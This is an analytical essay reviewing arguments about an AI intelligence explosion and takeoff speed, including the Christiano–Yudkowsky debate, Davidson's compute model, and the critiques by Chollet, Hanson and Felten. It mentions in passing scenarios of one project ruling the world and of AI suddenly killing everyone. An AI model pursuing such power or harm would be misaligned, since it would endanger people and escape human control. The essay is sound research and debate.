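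Their evidence on AI comes mostly from 2024 and 2025. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan contrasts the 40 percent of American adults who used generative AI with the share of working hours in which they used it, between 0.5 and 3.5 percent. The guide adds several more examples:

- ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently needed another year to reach 200 million.
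- Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.
- About 12 percent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

These figures show that having access to AI is different from using it, but they are weaker evidence that adoption must take decades. The same guide mentions that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a design change removed one of the barriers. The people in these surveys also had to fit a fairly unreliable assistant into their existing work, which might not be necessary with a system that could do a whole job. So far there is little sign of such a system's effects on employment. The journalist Derek Thompson points out that the number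 of radiologists and their wages are still rising, though the profession once seemed vulnerable to automation. He cites the AI researcher François Chollet's remark that AI still can't do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish.

The view implies little about the pace of progress inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so they insist that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. Someone could therefore accept everything they say about hospitals and law firms and still expect an intelligence explosion in a few laboratories, which can adopt their own tools as soon as they build them. The guide answers that no AI system can remove outside bottlenecks by improving its own design, but it concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong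 if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

They have since given that possibility more attention. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one through recursive self-improvement. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in November a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think that people and organisations will set the pace of social change. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They want to know how regulators could make trials faster.

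The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* questions the word "normal", arguing that AI would hardly be normal if it developed gradually over a few decades into something that could substitute for people in much of what they do. The complaint about the word is fair, but the dispute has little to do with the size of the change, since Narayanan himself compares AI to the industrial revolution. He and the people who expect an explosion disagree about how long the change will take and whether people will stay in control.

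### Kelly's moving mirage

Kelly published *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the essay that provoked Kurzweil's reply, on his site The Technium in 2006. He argued that anyone on an exponential curve will see a singularity just ahead, because the bend in an ordinary graph moves with the graph's end date. He reposted the essay in 2026 because he thought people still believed they were living through a singularity.

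Kelly's main example is the chart "Countdown to Singularity" from Kurzweil's book, which shows major events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis gives how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis gives the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking toward the present. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the present. The blogger Kevin Drum extended it to the present, where the gap shrinks to nothing and the Singularity seems to be happening now. Kelly added that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the Singularity in 1800.

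Kurzweil called extending the line "utterly invalid". On a logarithmic time axis, equal steps go from 1,000 years ago to 100, 10, 1 and a tenth of a year ago, but never reach today. The line heads towards whatever date the person drawing the chart chooses as zero. Kurzweil would extend a straight line only on a graph with an ordinary time axis and a logarithmic scale for the quantity. He wrote that the chart's only point was to show that acceleration had taken place.

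Kurzweil was right about the axes, but the chart fits his own theory badly. If the gap after each event is always a tenth of the time left before some final date, an event 1,000 years before that date is followed by another 100 years later, then another 90 years after that, and infinitely many fit in before the end. This is hyperbolic growth, which makes a straight line on this kind of chart. The best-fitting equation for Kurzweil's points reaches infinity in 2029. Andrey Korotayev, who analysed the curve in 2018, interprets that date as a turning point after which the pace of change will slow.

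Relying on the date would be unwise. Moving the zero point by 200 years changes the age of a million-year-old event by only 0.02%, so the ancient points would have lined up almost as well for Franklin as for Kurzweil. Only events from the last few centuries can distinguish a curve ending in 1800 from one ending in 2029. If the hyperbola ending in 2029 were real, the newest part of Franklin's line would have levelled off, because the gaps between events would not yet have been shrinking towards zero. But the importance of recent events is the hardest to judge, and people in any century may list more of what happened lately.

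Kelly also questioned whether people could start a chain of ever cleverer minds. A chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant but can't build a mind cleverer than its own, and people might be in the same position. Or they might manage to build one cleverer mind that could go no further. Kurzweil replied that a few small genetic changes, which gave humans a larger cortex and a more useful thumb, had made technology possible and so put humans over a threshold that chimpanzees haven't crossed. That explains why chimpanzees have no computers, but it doesn't show that people can start such a chain.

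Kelly's last argument was that nobody living through such a transition notices it. The people who first acquired language or writing experienced a continuous change, and only those who came later could see a break. He expected the next hundred years to feel ordinary too, even as something new formed.

Kelly's conclusion that the Singularity is "meaningless" goes further than his argument supports. He showed that a curve's steepness at the end of a graph is no sign that anything special is about to happen. This doesn't refute Kurzweil's Arpanet example, because its threshold depends on the number of people in the world, not on the curve's slope. It also doesn't refute Good's argument, which is about a change in who does the research.

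### Literal and metaphorical readings

*Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post by the computer scientist Ed Felten on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, compares three rates of growth. A bank account that pays 1 percent a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23. Computing capacity, by the usual rule of thumb, has doubled every 18 months for about fifty years, or 33 times, for a roughly ten-billion-fold increase. Felten finds this last rate remarkable, but all three quantities grow exponentially, and exponential growth does not by itself imply a singularity.

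Felten knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. Solomonoff's equations provide one on paper, though Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity they predict either. Felten also wrote that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Christiano objected in a comment that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over the long run. Population growth, for example, rose from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 percent. Felten's point about exponential growth does not depend on which of them is right about history.

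Philosophical critics present the ambiguity of "the Singularity" as a trilemma, in which the term is literal, metaphorical or nonsense. Read literally, it is an artefact of equations, like the infinite speed that a simple formula gives for water at the centre of a drain.

Read metaphorically, "singularity" means a radical transformation that people infer from accelerating trends, but the same data fit other curves. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every five years reaches 32 at year 25. One that starts out almost identically but has a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 31, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. By year 50, they reach 1,024 and 506. Theodore Modis, who studies such S-shaped curves, argues that natural growth always levels off eventually, including in technology. The critics conclude that if neither this reading nor the literal one works, people should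 drop the term.

The literal part of the trilemma is convincing, but hardly anyone expects infinite progress. The metaphorical part is less damaging than it looks, because a ceiling matters to the forecast only if it is low. If progress levels off at a million times human ability, the transformation still happens. The data don't rule out a ceiling, but they don't show where it is either, and Modis has conceded that methods for fitting S-curves have weaknesses. The critics do establish that past growth alone cannot support a confident forecast. The argument from self-improving machines doesn't depend on extending a trend, so it has to be judged on other grounds.

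### What an exponential future would keep

If progress stays exponential, "the Singularity" can still name the period in which machines go from well below human ability to well above it. Going from a tenth of human level to ten times human level takes between six and seven doublings. That is about 33 years if ability doubles every five years, less than 7 years if it doubles every year, and about 20 months if it doubles every three months. A 20-month transition would feel like an explosion to anyone living through it, even though the trend had never changed. The next hundredfold gain would take just as long, and the first would be special only because it passed human level. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most effects of that first gain would arrive decades later.

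Once machines do the research, though, steady exponential growth would need an explanation. Either each doubling would have to get harder as fast as the machines grew in speed and number, or something other than research effort, such as running experiments or building factories, would have to limit the rate of progress.

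## The case for a fast transition without a sudden jump

Some people agree with Good that AI will speed up its own improvement and expect the world to change completely within a few years, but they don't expect a break in the trend. They think AI will start to speed up research while it is still much worse at it than people are. The doubling time would then begin to fall long before machines took over research, and would keep falling smoothly as they did.

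### Soft and hard takeoffs

In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) contrasted soft and hard takeoffs. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people may disagree about exactly when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. Vinge saw reasons to think a hard takeoff plausible, even likely. He found it difficult to be optimistic about one, because the only warnings might be like those before an avalanche or an earthquake.

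Vinge's two kinds of transition differ in both length and warning, but the length of a transition doesn't determine how much warning comes before it. An eighteen-month transition could follow ten years of obvious signs. Christiano, the best-known defender of a "slow" takeoff, expects plenty of warning followed by very rapid change.

### Slightly worse and slightly earlier

Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would also transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power. So the world will already have changed enormously by the time the incredibly intelligent AI arrives.

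The argument also depends on economic incentives. Christiano argued that if a company can raise enough money to train a system that could take over the world, someone could have spent half as much six months earlier on a system that merely transformed the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. When a technology is worth that much, many people are already working on it and have found the easy improvements, so one clever idea rarely puts anyone far ahead.

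Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay online, Christiano put recent world growth at 3 to 4 percent a year, and the highest figure he cited was 5.5 percent, for 2006–2007.

| Growth of world output per year | Time to double |
|---|---|
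| 3% | 23 years |
| 5.5% | 13 years |
| 9% | 8 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

A "slow" takeoff therefore includes four years of growth at more than three times the 2006–2007 rate. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the next two take two years and one year. World output would then rise eightfold in seven years, compared with about 70 years at 3 percent annual growth.

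The test measures whether people will have a few very strange years in which to react, so it doesn't quite separate smooth growth from sudden growth. An economy that leapt overnight from 3 percent growth to 19 percent and stayed there for four years would pass, while a smooth hyperbolic curve with a growth exponent above 3 would fail, because each doubling would take less than a quarter as long as the one before. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, explains that those years matter because people could test AI systems a little below human level and governments would have time to get involved. The essay also reports that Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

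### Precursors that do very little

Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful system would have precursors, but denied that they would have much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor in Chicago became self-sustaining, it was very close to that point but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80 percent slower than their first successful plane. Nobody launched a currency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin.

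Yudkowsky's main example was human evolution. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Because natural selection adds only a limited number of genes at a time, Yudkowsky inferred that a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee's brain must have made a huge range of abilities possible at once. Brains that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting other people were general enough to build nuclear plants. If such a step exists for brains, AI developers might find one too.

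Christiano answered that natural selection had not favored scientific ability. Chimpanzees gained little from being slightly better at technology, so easy improvements could go unused for millions of years. The Astral Codex Ten essay compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has no sales department. When it finally opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. AI companies want useful systems from the start, so they are likely to find the easy gains early, while their systems are still weak. A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps*, a later discussion on the Alignment Forum, thought it obvious that simple changes had been available, and that the question was whether people would fail to find them, as evolution had.

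Yudkowsky granted that progress towards general ability should look at least somewhat different when people aim for it. But he objected that Christiano had only explained why the human case might not repeat itself, and had then gone back to assuming smooth progress. The objection seems right but limited. Human evolution shows that a small change in design can have enormous effects, and Christiano has to allow for that. But it is much weaker evidence about whether a large industry searching for such changes would find them only at the last moment.

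In a second conversation that November, Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed why investors might overlook general AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that a thousand years ago humans were still not the fastest creatures on Earth. An investor who cared only about running speed would have funded better cheetahs, although humans would one day build cars. Similarly, investors might invest heavily in specialised AI while general AI was still too weak to compete.

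Christiano thought this was the wrong comparison, because general AI may help the engineers who design robots long before it makes a good robot itself. He expected even mediocre general AI to be "spectacularly valuable" for research, and above all for AI research. If he is right, general AI will start to attract money years before the Singularity.

### Mediocre self-improvement

Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that AI will be mediocre at it before any AI is great at it. He imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research as a whole. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. If the first doubling takes a year and the pattern continues, his smooth path reaches a mathematical singularity after two years, much as Solomonoff's does after four or five years.

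He also asked why AI would overtake human researchers only when it could double its ability in ten seconds, rather than when it could do so in about a year, which is how long human researchers take to double it. He argued that if one system could go through an intelligence explosion in a day, a system built years earlier could have gone through one in a month, and would have done so first.

Yudkowsky replied that a nuclear chain reaction behaves very differently just below its threshold and just above it. He added that "before", in the argument he was answering, might mean a month or an hour before. People took about 10,000 years, a very short time in evolutionary terms, to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI.

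The arithmetic of chain reactions supports Christiano more than this suggests, because feedback multiplies human ideas even below the threshold. Suppose each improvement triggers some number of further improvements, that this number rises by 0.1 a year, and that the chains play out quickly.

| Time before the threshold | Further improvements triggered by each one | Total improvements from each human idea |
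|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 years | 0.8 | 5 |
| 1 year | 0.9 | 10 |
| 5 weeks | 0.99 | 100 |

People would see research become twice as productive five years before the threshold and ten times as productive one year before it. They would get much less warning if the strength of the feedback rose by 0.1 a month, and none if a single discovery took it from 0.5 to 1.1. A sudden takeoff therefore requires both a threshold and feedback that strengthens quickly or in leaps. Yudkowsky expects leaps. He compared his picture to adding a gear to a machine, after which things start to happen, rather than to turning up a dial by 50 percent.

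The Astral Codex Ten essay argues that the leaps are unlikely. Research uses both human and AI labour, and the human hours needed for each breakthrough can shrink to almost nothing before they reach zero, so removing the last of them should make little difference. Its example is a laboratory where interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems. The example shows that partial help is possible, but not that AI will spend years at that stage.

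### Davidson's estimate of three years

Davidson's forecast of about three years comes from *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report that tries to quantify the smooth path. It uses a single measure, effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

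Davidson's best guess was that training an AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. He thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He then estimated how quickly developers would increase effective compute by that much.

1. In a simple version, people do all the research and effective compute grows about threefold a year. The transition takes 8 years.
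2. A fuller account of human investment, with more bottlenecks, lengthens it to about 12 years.
3. If AI takes over research tasks as it becomes able to do them, the time falls to about 5 years.
4. Running the model many times with different assumptions gives a median of about 3 years, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work.

Feedback thus cuts the time from 12 years to 5 without a sudden jump. Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after that, mainly because software efficiency was already doubling about once a year and human-level AI would increase the effort going into software more than tenfold.

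Davidson was very uncertain about how long the transition would take. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post about the report, he gave a 10 percent chance to a transition of under three months and a 20 percent chance to one of more than ten years. A transition of under three months would be hard to tell from a sudden one.

Davidson's model assumes that abilities improve continuously with research, so it cannot settle the argument with Yudkowsky over whether there will be a jump. It shows only that a transition can be short without one. The model also leaves out delays in putting AI to use, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider decisive for the wider economy.

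Some of Davidson's inputs are already out of date. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year through better chips, more spending and more efficient software. At that rate, effective compute would cross the 10,000-fold gap in four years even if AI did none of the research. Davidson's simple version took twice as long because he expected the supply of chips to limit spending on training.

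### Several transformations instead of one

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what happens after human-level AI, defines AGI as AI that is roughly as capable as a median person at most cognitive tasks. To count as artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The gap between the two is large, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that people should expect "a series of transformative societal changes" across science and technology instead of a single step when AGI arrives.

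Progress might be spread out for several reasons. Today's AI is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, so the first AGI will probably be far above human level in many fields. AGI could then lead to ASI by four routes, which could run in parallel: larger systems, new kinds of AI, large groups of AI systems working together, and recursive self-improvement. Falling prices would spread the effects out further. If the cost of running a given AI task falls fourfold a year, a task that costs a billion dollars today will cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand in ten. Governments and large companies would therefore be able to use a new ability first, and everyone else later.

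A transition can be very fast without a sudden jump. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could produce hyperbolic growth, although they expect bottlenecks to end it well before infinity. They also say progress might reach the limits of current methods by the end of the decade, so they are only suggesting what acceleration would look like if it continued. Christiano's argument leads to the same expectation, because AI slightly worse than the final system would cause transformations of its own.

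### Telling the two views apart beforehand

Defenders of an intelligence explosion and defenders of a smooth takeoff both expect AI to improve itself, and both can accept a transition of a year or two. They disagree about the period just before it. Christiano holds that AI makes research much faster even when it can do only part of the work, while Yudkowsky holds that AI may be only moderately useful until it crosses some threshold of generality or self-improvement.

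World output is a poor way to decide between Christiano's forecast and Yudkowsky's. When the two looked for a bet, Yudkowsky agreed that 10 percent growth in a year, clearly caused by AI, would look much more like Christiano's forecast coming true. But he expected regulation to keep output on trend until AI suddenly killed everyone. He said researchers can design a vaccine in a day but then need years to get permission to sell it. Ordinary growth could therefore mean either that AI can't do much or that regulation limits its use.

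The speed of AI research would be more informative, because laboratories can use their own systems without waiting for the rest of the economy. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computation needed for a given task falls. If that pace doubles and doubles again while people still do a substantial part of the work, Christiano is probably right. If AI takes over most of the work and the pace hardly changes until AI does all of it, Yudkowsky's threshold becomes more believable. If the pace doesn't change even after AI does all the work, neither has described the process correctly.

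A smooth line on a graph is weak evidence that the effects on society will be gradual. An Astral Codex Ten essay describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the rate is the same. Yudkowsky argued that forecasters can't tell in advance which point on such a line will matter. Christiano replied that he was willing to predict gradual change in jobs, revenue or any other measure Yudkowsky chose.

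They could also watch where large advances come from. In November 2021 Yudkowsky proposed EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from far less play than its predecessors, as a counterexample to Christiano's view. At first he thought the gain might be tenfold or more. A closer estimate was about fourfold, in line with earlier years, and DeepMind soon published similar results. Yudkowsky conceded the point. Christiano said that his view would be in serious trouble if a clever idea in a field with few researchers led to a major AI application, and that close to the transition even one such case would be enough.

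## The objection that people have long improved themselves without an explosion

The forecasts of Good, Yudkowsky and Christiano all rely on feedback, in which better AI leads to better AI research. But people have been getting better at inventing for thousands of years. They wrote down what they had learned so that later generations could start from it, built schools, worked out how to test ideas by experiment, and made computers that do calculations no person could finish. Each of these made further inventions easier to find, and progress still came gradually. Set out as an argument, the objection runs:

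1. If getting better at making improvements were enough to cause an explosion, every system that did it for long enough would explode.
2. Human civilization has been getting better at making improvements for millennia.
3. Human civilization has not exploded.
4. So getting better at making improvements is not enough to cause an explosion.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is the safest. In a 2013 comment thread at Econlib, an economics site, a reader named Romeo Stevens counted pencil and paper, computers and organisational competence as ways people enhance their own intelligence. The third premise is less secure because it depends on what counts as an explosion and how one measures a civilization's progress.

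### Feedback loops that did not run away

Chollet made the fullest case in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that no single human brain can design an intelligence greater than itself. He thought only civilization as a whole might do so, with its books, computers, mathematics and internet, and that an AI cleverer than any person would be one more contributor to that system. "The recursive loop has been in action for a long time", he wrote, and he expected better brains to change it no more than earlier aids to intelligence had. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

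He gave several reasons why the loop doesn't run away. When one part of a system improves, the other parts begin to hold it back. A system with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them. And as knowledge grows, students need longer to learn it and then work in narrower fields.

Chollet's everyday examples were robots that build better robots, empires whose size helps them expand, and investors whose money makes more money. Investing is an awkward example because Chollet denied that any complex real system keeps multiplying by a constant factor, yet money reinvested at 7 percent a year doubles about every ten years. It shows that a feedback loop can run for decades without an explosion, but not that such loops make only linear progress.

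The software engineer Ramez Naam found a closer parallel to AI in the chip maker Intel. Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a 2010 essay in which Naam called large groups of people working with computers superhuman intelligences that already exist. Intel's engineers use computers to design chips, and faster chips let them run more sophisticated simulations and leave more of the design work to software. Intel's product thus directly improves its ability to make the next one, but Naam saw no takeoff. Growth at Intel and Google had slowed in percentage terms as the companies got larger, and he concluded that negative feedback tends to slow positive feedback.

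Naam looked at the size of the companies, which depends on demand for their products. The chips themselves are a better test. Their capacity grew exponentially, in line with Moore's law, but the doubling time stayed at about 18 months while the engineers' computers became millions of times faster. Either each doubling had become much harder, or the speed of those computers never limited the engineers' progress.

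Vinding adds that Intel is only a small part of the world economy and depends on the rest of it. If a million times as many agents were suddenly writing software, the supply of hardware and energy would soon limit them. He therefore thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can.

Kelly traced the loop back much further. In his essay on The Technium, he wrote that if evolution counts as a kind of learning, intelligence "has been bootstrapping itself all along", with no separate points on the curve. But this wider definition is a problem for the objection, because natural selection needed millions of years for changes comparable to those people have made in centuries. A history that includes both therefore contains at least one enormous change of pace. That change may have been smooth, as Kelly believes, but Vinge expected the same kind of change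 to happen again.

### Hanson's theory of betterness

*The Betterness Explosion*, a 2011 post by the economist Robin Hanson on his blog Overcoming Bias, parodies the argument that getting "better at getting better" leads to runaway growth. In the parody, someone discovers the basics of a theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and also to improve the theory. After several rounds, this person can start a better business, win elections or raise a better army, and soon owns or rules the world, which would make it very important that the discoverer be nice.

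Nobody expects to find a single theory that makes everything better, and Hanson thought "intelligence" was nearly as broad a term as "everything." People who call a machine, a company or a nation intelligent mostly mean that it is good at many things, and there is usually no quick way to improve many things together. He made an exception for removing an artificial handicap, as when someone too drugged to think recovers many abilities at once after the drug wears off. Hanson didn't say an intelligence explosion was impossible, but he wanted clearer signs that a powerful general theory of intelligence existed before he would take fears of an explosion seriously.

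One reader objected that a common set of mechanisms could well lie behind all intelligent behaviour, whereas a better cup of tea, a better car and a better planet have no mechanism in common. Another thought that nobody would need a theory of intelligence, because someone with a mind in software could add some neurons, see whether it ran mazes better, and keep the changes that worked. AI's development since 2011 supports these readers. Developers have improved AI's performance in translation, programming and mathematics together by training larger networks on more data, without a theory of intelligence. They have also needed rapidly growing amounts of computing power, so Hanson was right that broad improvement is expensive.

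Hanson appealed more directly to experience when he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Overcoming Bias. People already "try to innovate new ways to innovate", he wrote, and they find it very hard. He added that if better software makes it easier to write more software, that may help the rest of the world nearly as much as it helps the project that wrote it. He compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry was coming and picturing a blacksmith creating it alone.

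Hanson was arguing against a "local explosion", in which one small project overtakes the rest of the world within weeks. He accepted that smarter machines might greatly speed up the growth of the whole economy. In the reply that appears in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he also accepted that the pace of change has risen over the very long term, mostly in big transitions from primates to humans, then to farming and then to industry. His version of the objection therefore does not depend on Chollet's claim that progress is linear. It also allows for a short transition, provided that many organisations go through it together.

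### Felten's question

In his second post on the Singularity, on the Princeton CITP blog in January 2018, Felten challenged believers to explain, consistently with their other claims, why the Singularity hasn't happened already. He planned to address this in his next post, but in an update on January 8 he postponed it to a later one.

Good could have answered this objection easily, because his argument is about what would follow once someone built an ultraintelligent machine, and nobody had. The objection is much harder to answer for anyone who thinks an explosion follows whenever intelligent beings improve their tools for thinking, because on that view the explosion should have started no later than the invention of writing.

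### How Chollet measured progress

Chollet's 2017 essay relies on the claim that civilization has made only "measurably linear progress" in solving problems. He had already explained his reasoning in *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), where he compared the resources going into science with the progress it made. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, a 256-fold increase, and then grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Their computing power also grew exponentially. Yet he judged that physics had advanced about as much between 1890 and 1940 as between 1940 and 1990, or perhaps slightly more. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, but libraries of algorithms were only a few times better.

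If these judgments are right, they strongly support Chollet. Ten times as many scientists, with better tools, took the same 50 years to make the same amount of progress, so each step took ten times as much work as the one before. If that pattern continued, AI would have to multiply research effort tenfold every half-century just to keep progress at its present pace. But if AI multiplied the effort by a thousand overnight, the next half-century's worth of progress would take six months, the following one five years, the third 50 years and the fourth 500. Chollet's pattern therefore allows a large trend break, although it rules out a lasting explosion.

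His measurements are the weak point. He rejected patent counts as a measure of progress because they reflect how many people work in a field, and relied instead on his impression of the impact of discoveries. He admitted that he hadn't gathered data, and told readers to treat his model as something from "a random blog". He later added a note that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison of Stripe and the scientist Michael Nielsen provided the data.

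Patents are no more reliable as evidence that progress is slowing down. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in an AI newsletter, repeats a passage on the "complexity brake", Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The passage's evidence is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. If Chollet is right about what patents measure, that peak is weak evidence about the speed of science.

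Other sceptics disagree about the facts. Felten reported that the algorithms for computer chess had improved exponentially, while Chollet saw little improvement in algorithms generally. Both may be right, since Felten was considering how well programs perform and Chollet how much programmers know. The choice of physics also matters, because relativity and quantum mechanics both date from between 1890 and 1940. Yudkowsky rejected Chollet's claim about the past 10,000 years but broadly agreed with him about science in recent history.

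### Chollet's model of discovery

Chollet explained linear progress with a small simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with an impact and a required effort drawn at random from 0 to 100. Researchers take turns, each with 100 points of effort, and choose whichever remaining discoveries give them the most impact. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet interpreted this as an exponential decline, which an exponentially growing number of researchers would cancel out, leaving linear progress.

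The three figures don't fit an exponential decline. The second researcher achieved 39 percent as much as the first, but the third achieved 79 percent as much as the second. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 are close to a rule in which total impact rises with the square root of the number of researchers. Chollet's assumptions do lead to that rule until good discoveries start to run out. Under this rule, four times as many researchers make twice as much total progress. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, progress also grows exponentially, at half the rate. Chollet's simulation therefore doesn't produce the linear progress he wanted to explain.

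Chollet then considered an AI that uses each discovery to speed up its search for the next, and assumed that the impact of successive discoveries falls by a constant factor. If each has half the impact of the one before, their total impact never reaches twice that of the first. The AI's speed levels off, its discoveries become negligible, and progress stalls, though he acknowledged that progress might look exponential for a while.

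Under the square-root rule, by contrast, the AI's speed rises exactly as fast as further discoveries get harder, so progress is linear until the discoveries run out. This fits Chollet's view of civilization better than his own calculation does, and there is still no explosion. But the rule treats impact and effort as uniformly random only for lack of data, and other assumptions would give other rules. New fields also keep opening, and the rule assumes that the search for them follows the same pattern.

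### Linear on one scale and exponential on another

Felten had better data than Chollet, from computer chess. Chess players use the Elo rating, in which a lead of 100 points means that the stronger player should win 64 percent of the time. Over more than 30 years, the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line while computing capacity and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially. Felten suggested that designing machines might be similar, with exponential gains in a machine's intelligence bringing only linear gains in its ability to design other machines. His equation for this case is:

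growth of intelligence per year = constant × log(intelligence)

After T years, intelligence has grown roughly in proportion to T × log T, which is only a little faster than linear growth. Felten found it plausible that machine design works this way, though he didn't think anyone could be sure. He therefore doubted Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The straight line depends on the scale, however. Elo points measure the logarithm of the odds of winning.

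| Lead in Elo points | Expected score of the stronger player | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1,000 to 1 |

If a program gains the same number of rating points every year, its odds of beating an opponent who doesn't improve grow exponentially. Its progress is therefore linear when measured in points and exponential when measured in odds.

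Felten's conclusion depends on whether his equation measures intelligence by rating points or by odds. If each doubling of computing power adds 120 points, it also doubles the odds. If the equation uses odds, the growth exponent is then 1 and intelligence grows exponentially. If each doubling adds more than 120 points, that exponent is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic. Chess records can't show whether a machine's ability to design other machines is more like its rating or its odds.

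Chollet's impressions of physics raise the same problem, and progress in physics has no unit at all. Kevin Kenny, a reader of Felten's first post at CITP, commented that people seldom perceive absolute change, only proportional change. Replacing a clerk who needs a minute for a ledger entry with an adding machine that takes a couple of seconds seems a huge step, but nobody notices an extra hundred operations a second on a computer that already does billions. If Chollet compared each half-century of physics with what physicists knew when it began, two equally impressive periods could each have doubled their knowledge, which would be exponential growth. He could also have meant equal absolute amounts, and his comparison doesn't specify which.

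Economic output does have a unit. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the entrepreneur Flo Crivello replied to Chollet that civilization has "already gone exponential", citing graphs of world population and of output per person. The second graph shows that productivity rose too, not just population. For most of history, he wrote, someone could have travelled a hundred years into the future and barely noticed a difference. The computer scientist Boaz Barak also disagreed with Chollet about the pace. He thought science had accelerated because people use it to do more science, as when physicists run computer simulations and engineers use quantum physics to build computers.

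Crivello's graphs are strong evidence against Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice. Output per person is an imperfect measure of problem-solving, since it also rises when workers get more machines of the same kind, but it could hardly have grown so much without better methods. Crivello also said that we are already living in the singularity, which the graphs don't establish. Someone who expects ordinary progress would predict exponential growth of a few percent a year. To overturn the third premise, the graphs would have to show the growth rate itself rising sharply, as Hanson thinks it did in the great transitions.

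### How much the objection proves

If civilization has improved its own ability to improve without an explosion, then feedback alone doesn't guarantee one, and it is a mistake to argue that AI must explode simply because AI will improve AI. Chalmers avoids this mistake because he also requires each generation to bring a proportional gain.

The title of Chollet's 2017 essay makes a much stronger claim, that an explosion is impossible, and history can't support it in this way. A lump of uranium too small to sustain a chain reaction also contains feedback. Someone who watched it for a thousand years could correctly conclude that feedback isn't enough for an explosion, but would be wrong to conclude that no lump of uranium can explode. A gradual past also doesn't rule out a later explosion in the same system, because hyperbolic growth looks gradual for most of its course.

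In a later calculation, quoted by the essayist Gwern, Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of its level. He concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Naam overlooks the fact that the team has already built something twice as intelligent as itself. If the team is at level 1 and its AI is at level 2, the AI has twice the team's ability, so in the same time it should be able to design a successor √2 times as intelligent as the one the team designed. That successor would be at level 2.83, an improvement of 41 percent. The next two improvements would be 19 percent and 9 percent, and no machine in the series would pass level 4.

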